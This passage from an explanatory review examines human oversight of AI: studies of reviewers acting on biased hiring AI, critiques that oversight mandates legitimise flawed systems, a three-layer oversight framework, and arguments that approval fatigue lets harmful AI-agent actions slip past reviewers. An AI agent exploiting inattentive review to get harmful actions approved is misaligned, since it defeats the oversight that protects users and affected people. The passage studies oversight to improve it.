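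The overseers may not have trusted the AI too much, since EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team's earlier account, says they largely ignored its advice. People who ignore a discriminatory AI avoid some of its bias but still act on their own. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the overseers' existing prejudices, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

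The study compared two kinds of AI, not right and wrong recommendations. Even a discriminatory AI assesses many candidates reasonably, and an unfair rejection looks much like a fair one. This bias may be visible only across hundreds of decisions, and a reviewer who judges one applicant at a time never sees them together. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to catch discrimination, but weaker evidence about errors that are visible in a single case, such as a missed bleed.

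Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to try doesn't make the algorithm safer, but it does make it easier to defend, because an agency can point to the official who approved each decision. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. Citing Green, they warn of an illusion of control, and add that organisations may shift the blame for failures from designers to overseers.

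They still think oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately and test it. Call workers in Allegheny County give that view some support, because they departed from wrong risk scores more often than from right ones. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and oversight may work better or worse depending on whether the reviewer is a call worker with access to family records or an official who sees only a score. But even where oversight could work, Green's objection applies if the law lets an agency claim the benefit of oversight without showing that its reviewers catch errors. Requiring agencies to measure detection and false override rates before deployment would answer much of that objection, though it would not settle whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

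### Oversight beyond the single case

Gaube and colleagues' framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar, addresses errors that a person reviewing one case cannot see. It divides oversight into three layers. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report. In the *systemic* layer, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or restrict its use. In the *compliance* layer, officials enforce legal and contractual duties.

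Each layer repeats the same four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A radiologist who notices that the AI has missed a bleed and changes the report helps one patient. If the radiologist also reports the error and a safety officer finds 20 like it, the hospital can stop using the tool for that kind of scan, which protects patients whose scans would have gone to a less observant colleague. At the systemic layer, comparing outcomes for men and women could also have revealed the biased recommendations in the Commission's experiment.

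Under the framework, overseers can monitor successfully only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They can intervene successfully only if they are able to act and a suitable action is available. Checking each condition separately helps to diagnose a low detection rate. Radiologists who never look at an unmarked cancer need a different remedy from those who look at it and judge it harmless, and making overrides easier would help neither group. Training cannot solve the problem when local managers forbid overrides, as some did in Poland.

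The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This revealed gaps in responsibility, but they didn't test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors or harm fewer people.

### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and may ask a person to approve some of them. The reviewer then has to judge the sequence of actions as well as the final answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes people less able to check the agent's work. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and users who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying close attention. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose track of what the agent is doing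 and may lose the skill to judge it.

Even a reviewer whose attention never declined would struggle with long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 39%, compared with 63% without review. Any decline in attention over the task would raise that chance. Developers may also train later agents on the approvals, so an approval that a tired user gave without reading can teach an agent that the action was right.

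Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan the user hasn't followed. They think better explanations and logs would help but may not solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them.

The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker than the evidence for inattention. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how many of an agent's errors people catch. The colonoscopy studies, which measured performance without AI, had conflicting results on whether skill declined. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents group related actions for review and need approval only for consequential ones, so that people make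 fewer decisions and see each in context. But a reviewer who approves ten actions at once can miss errors in all ten, so a test of this design would have to plant errors inside the groups.
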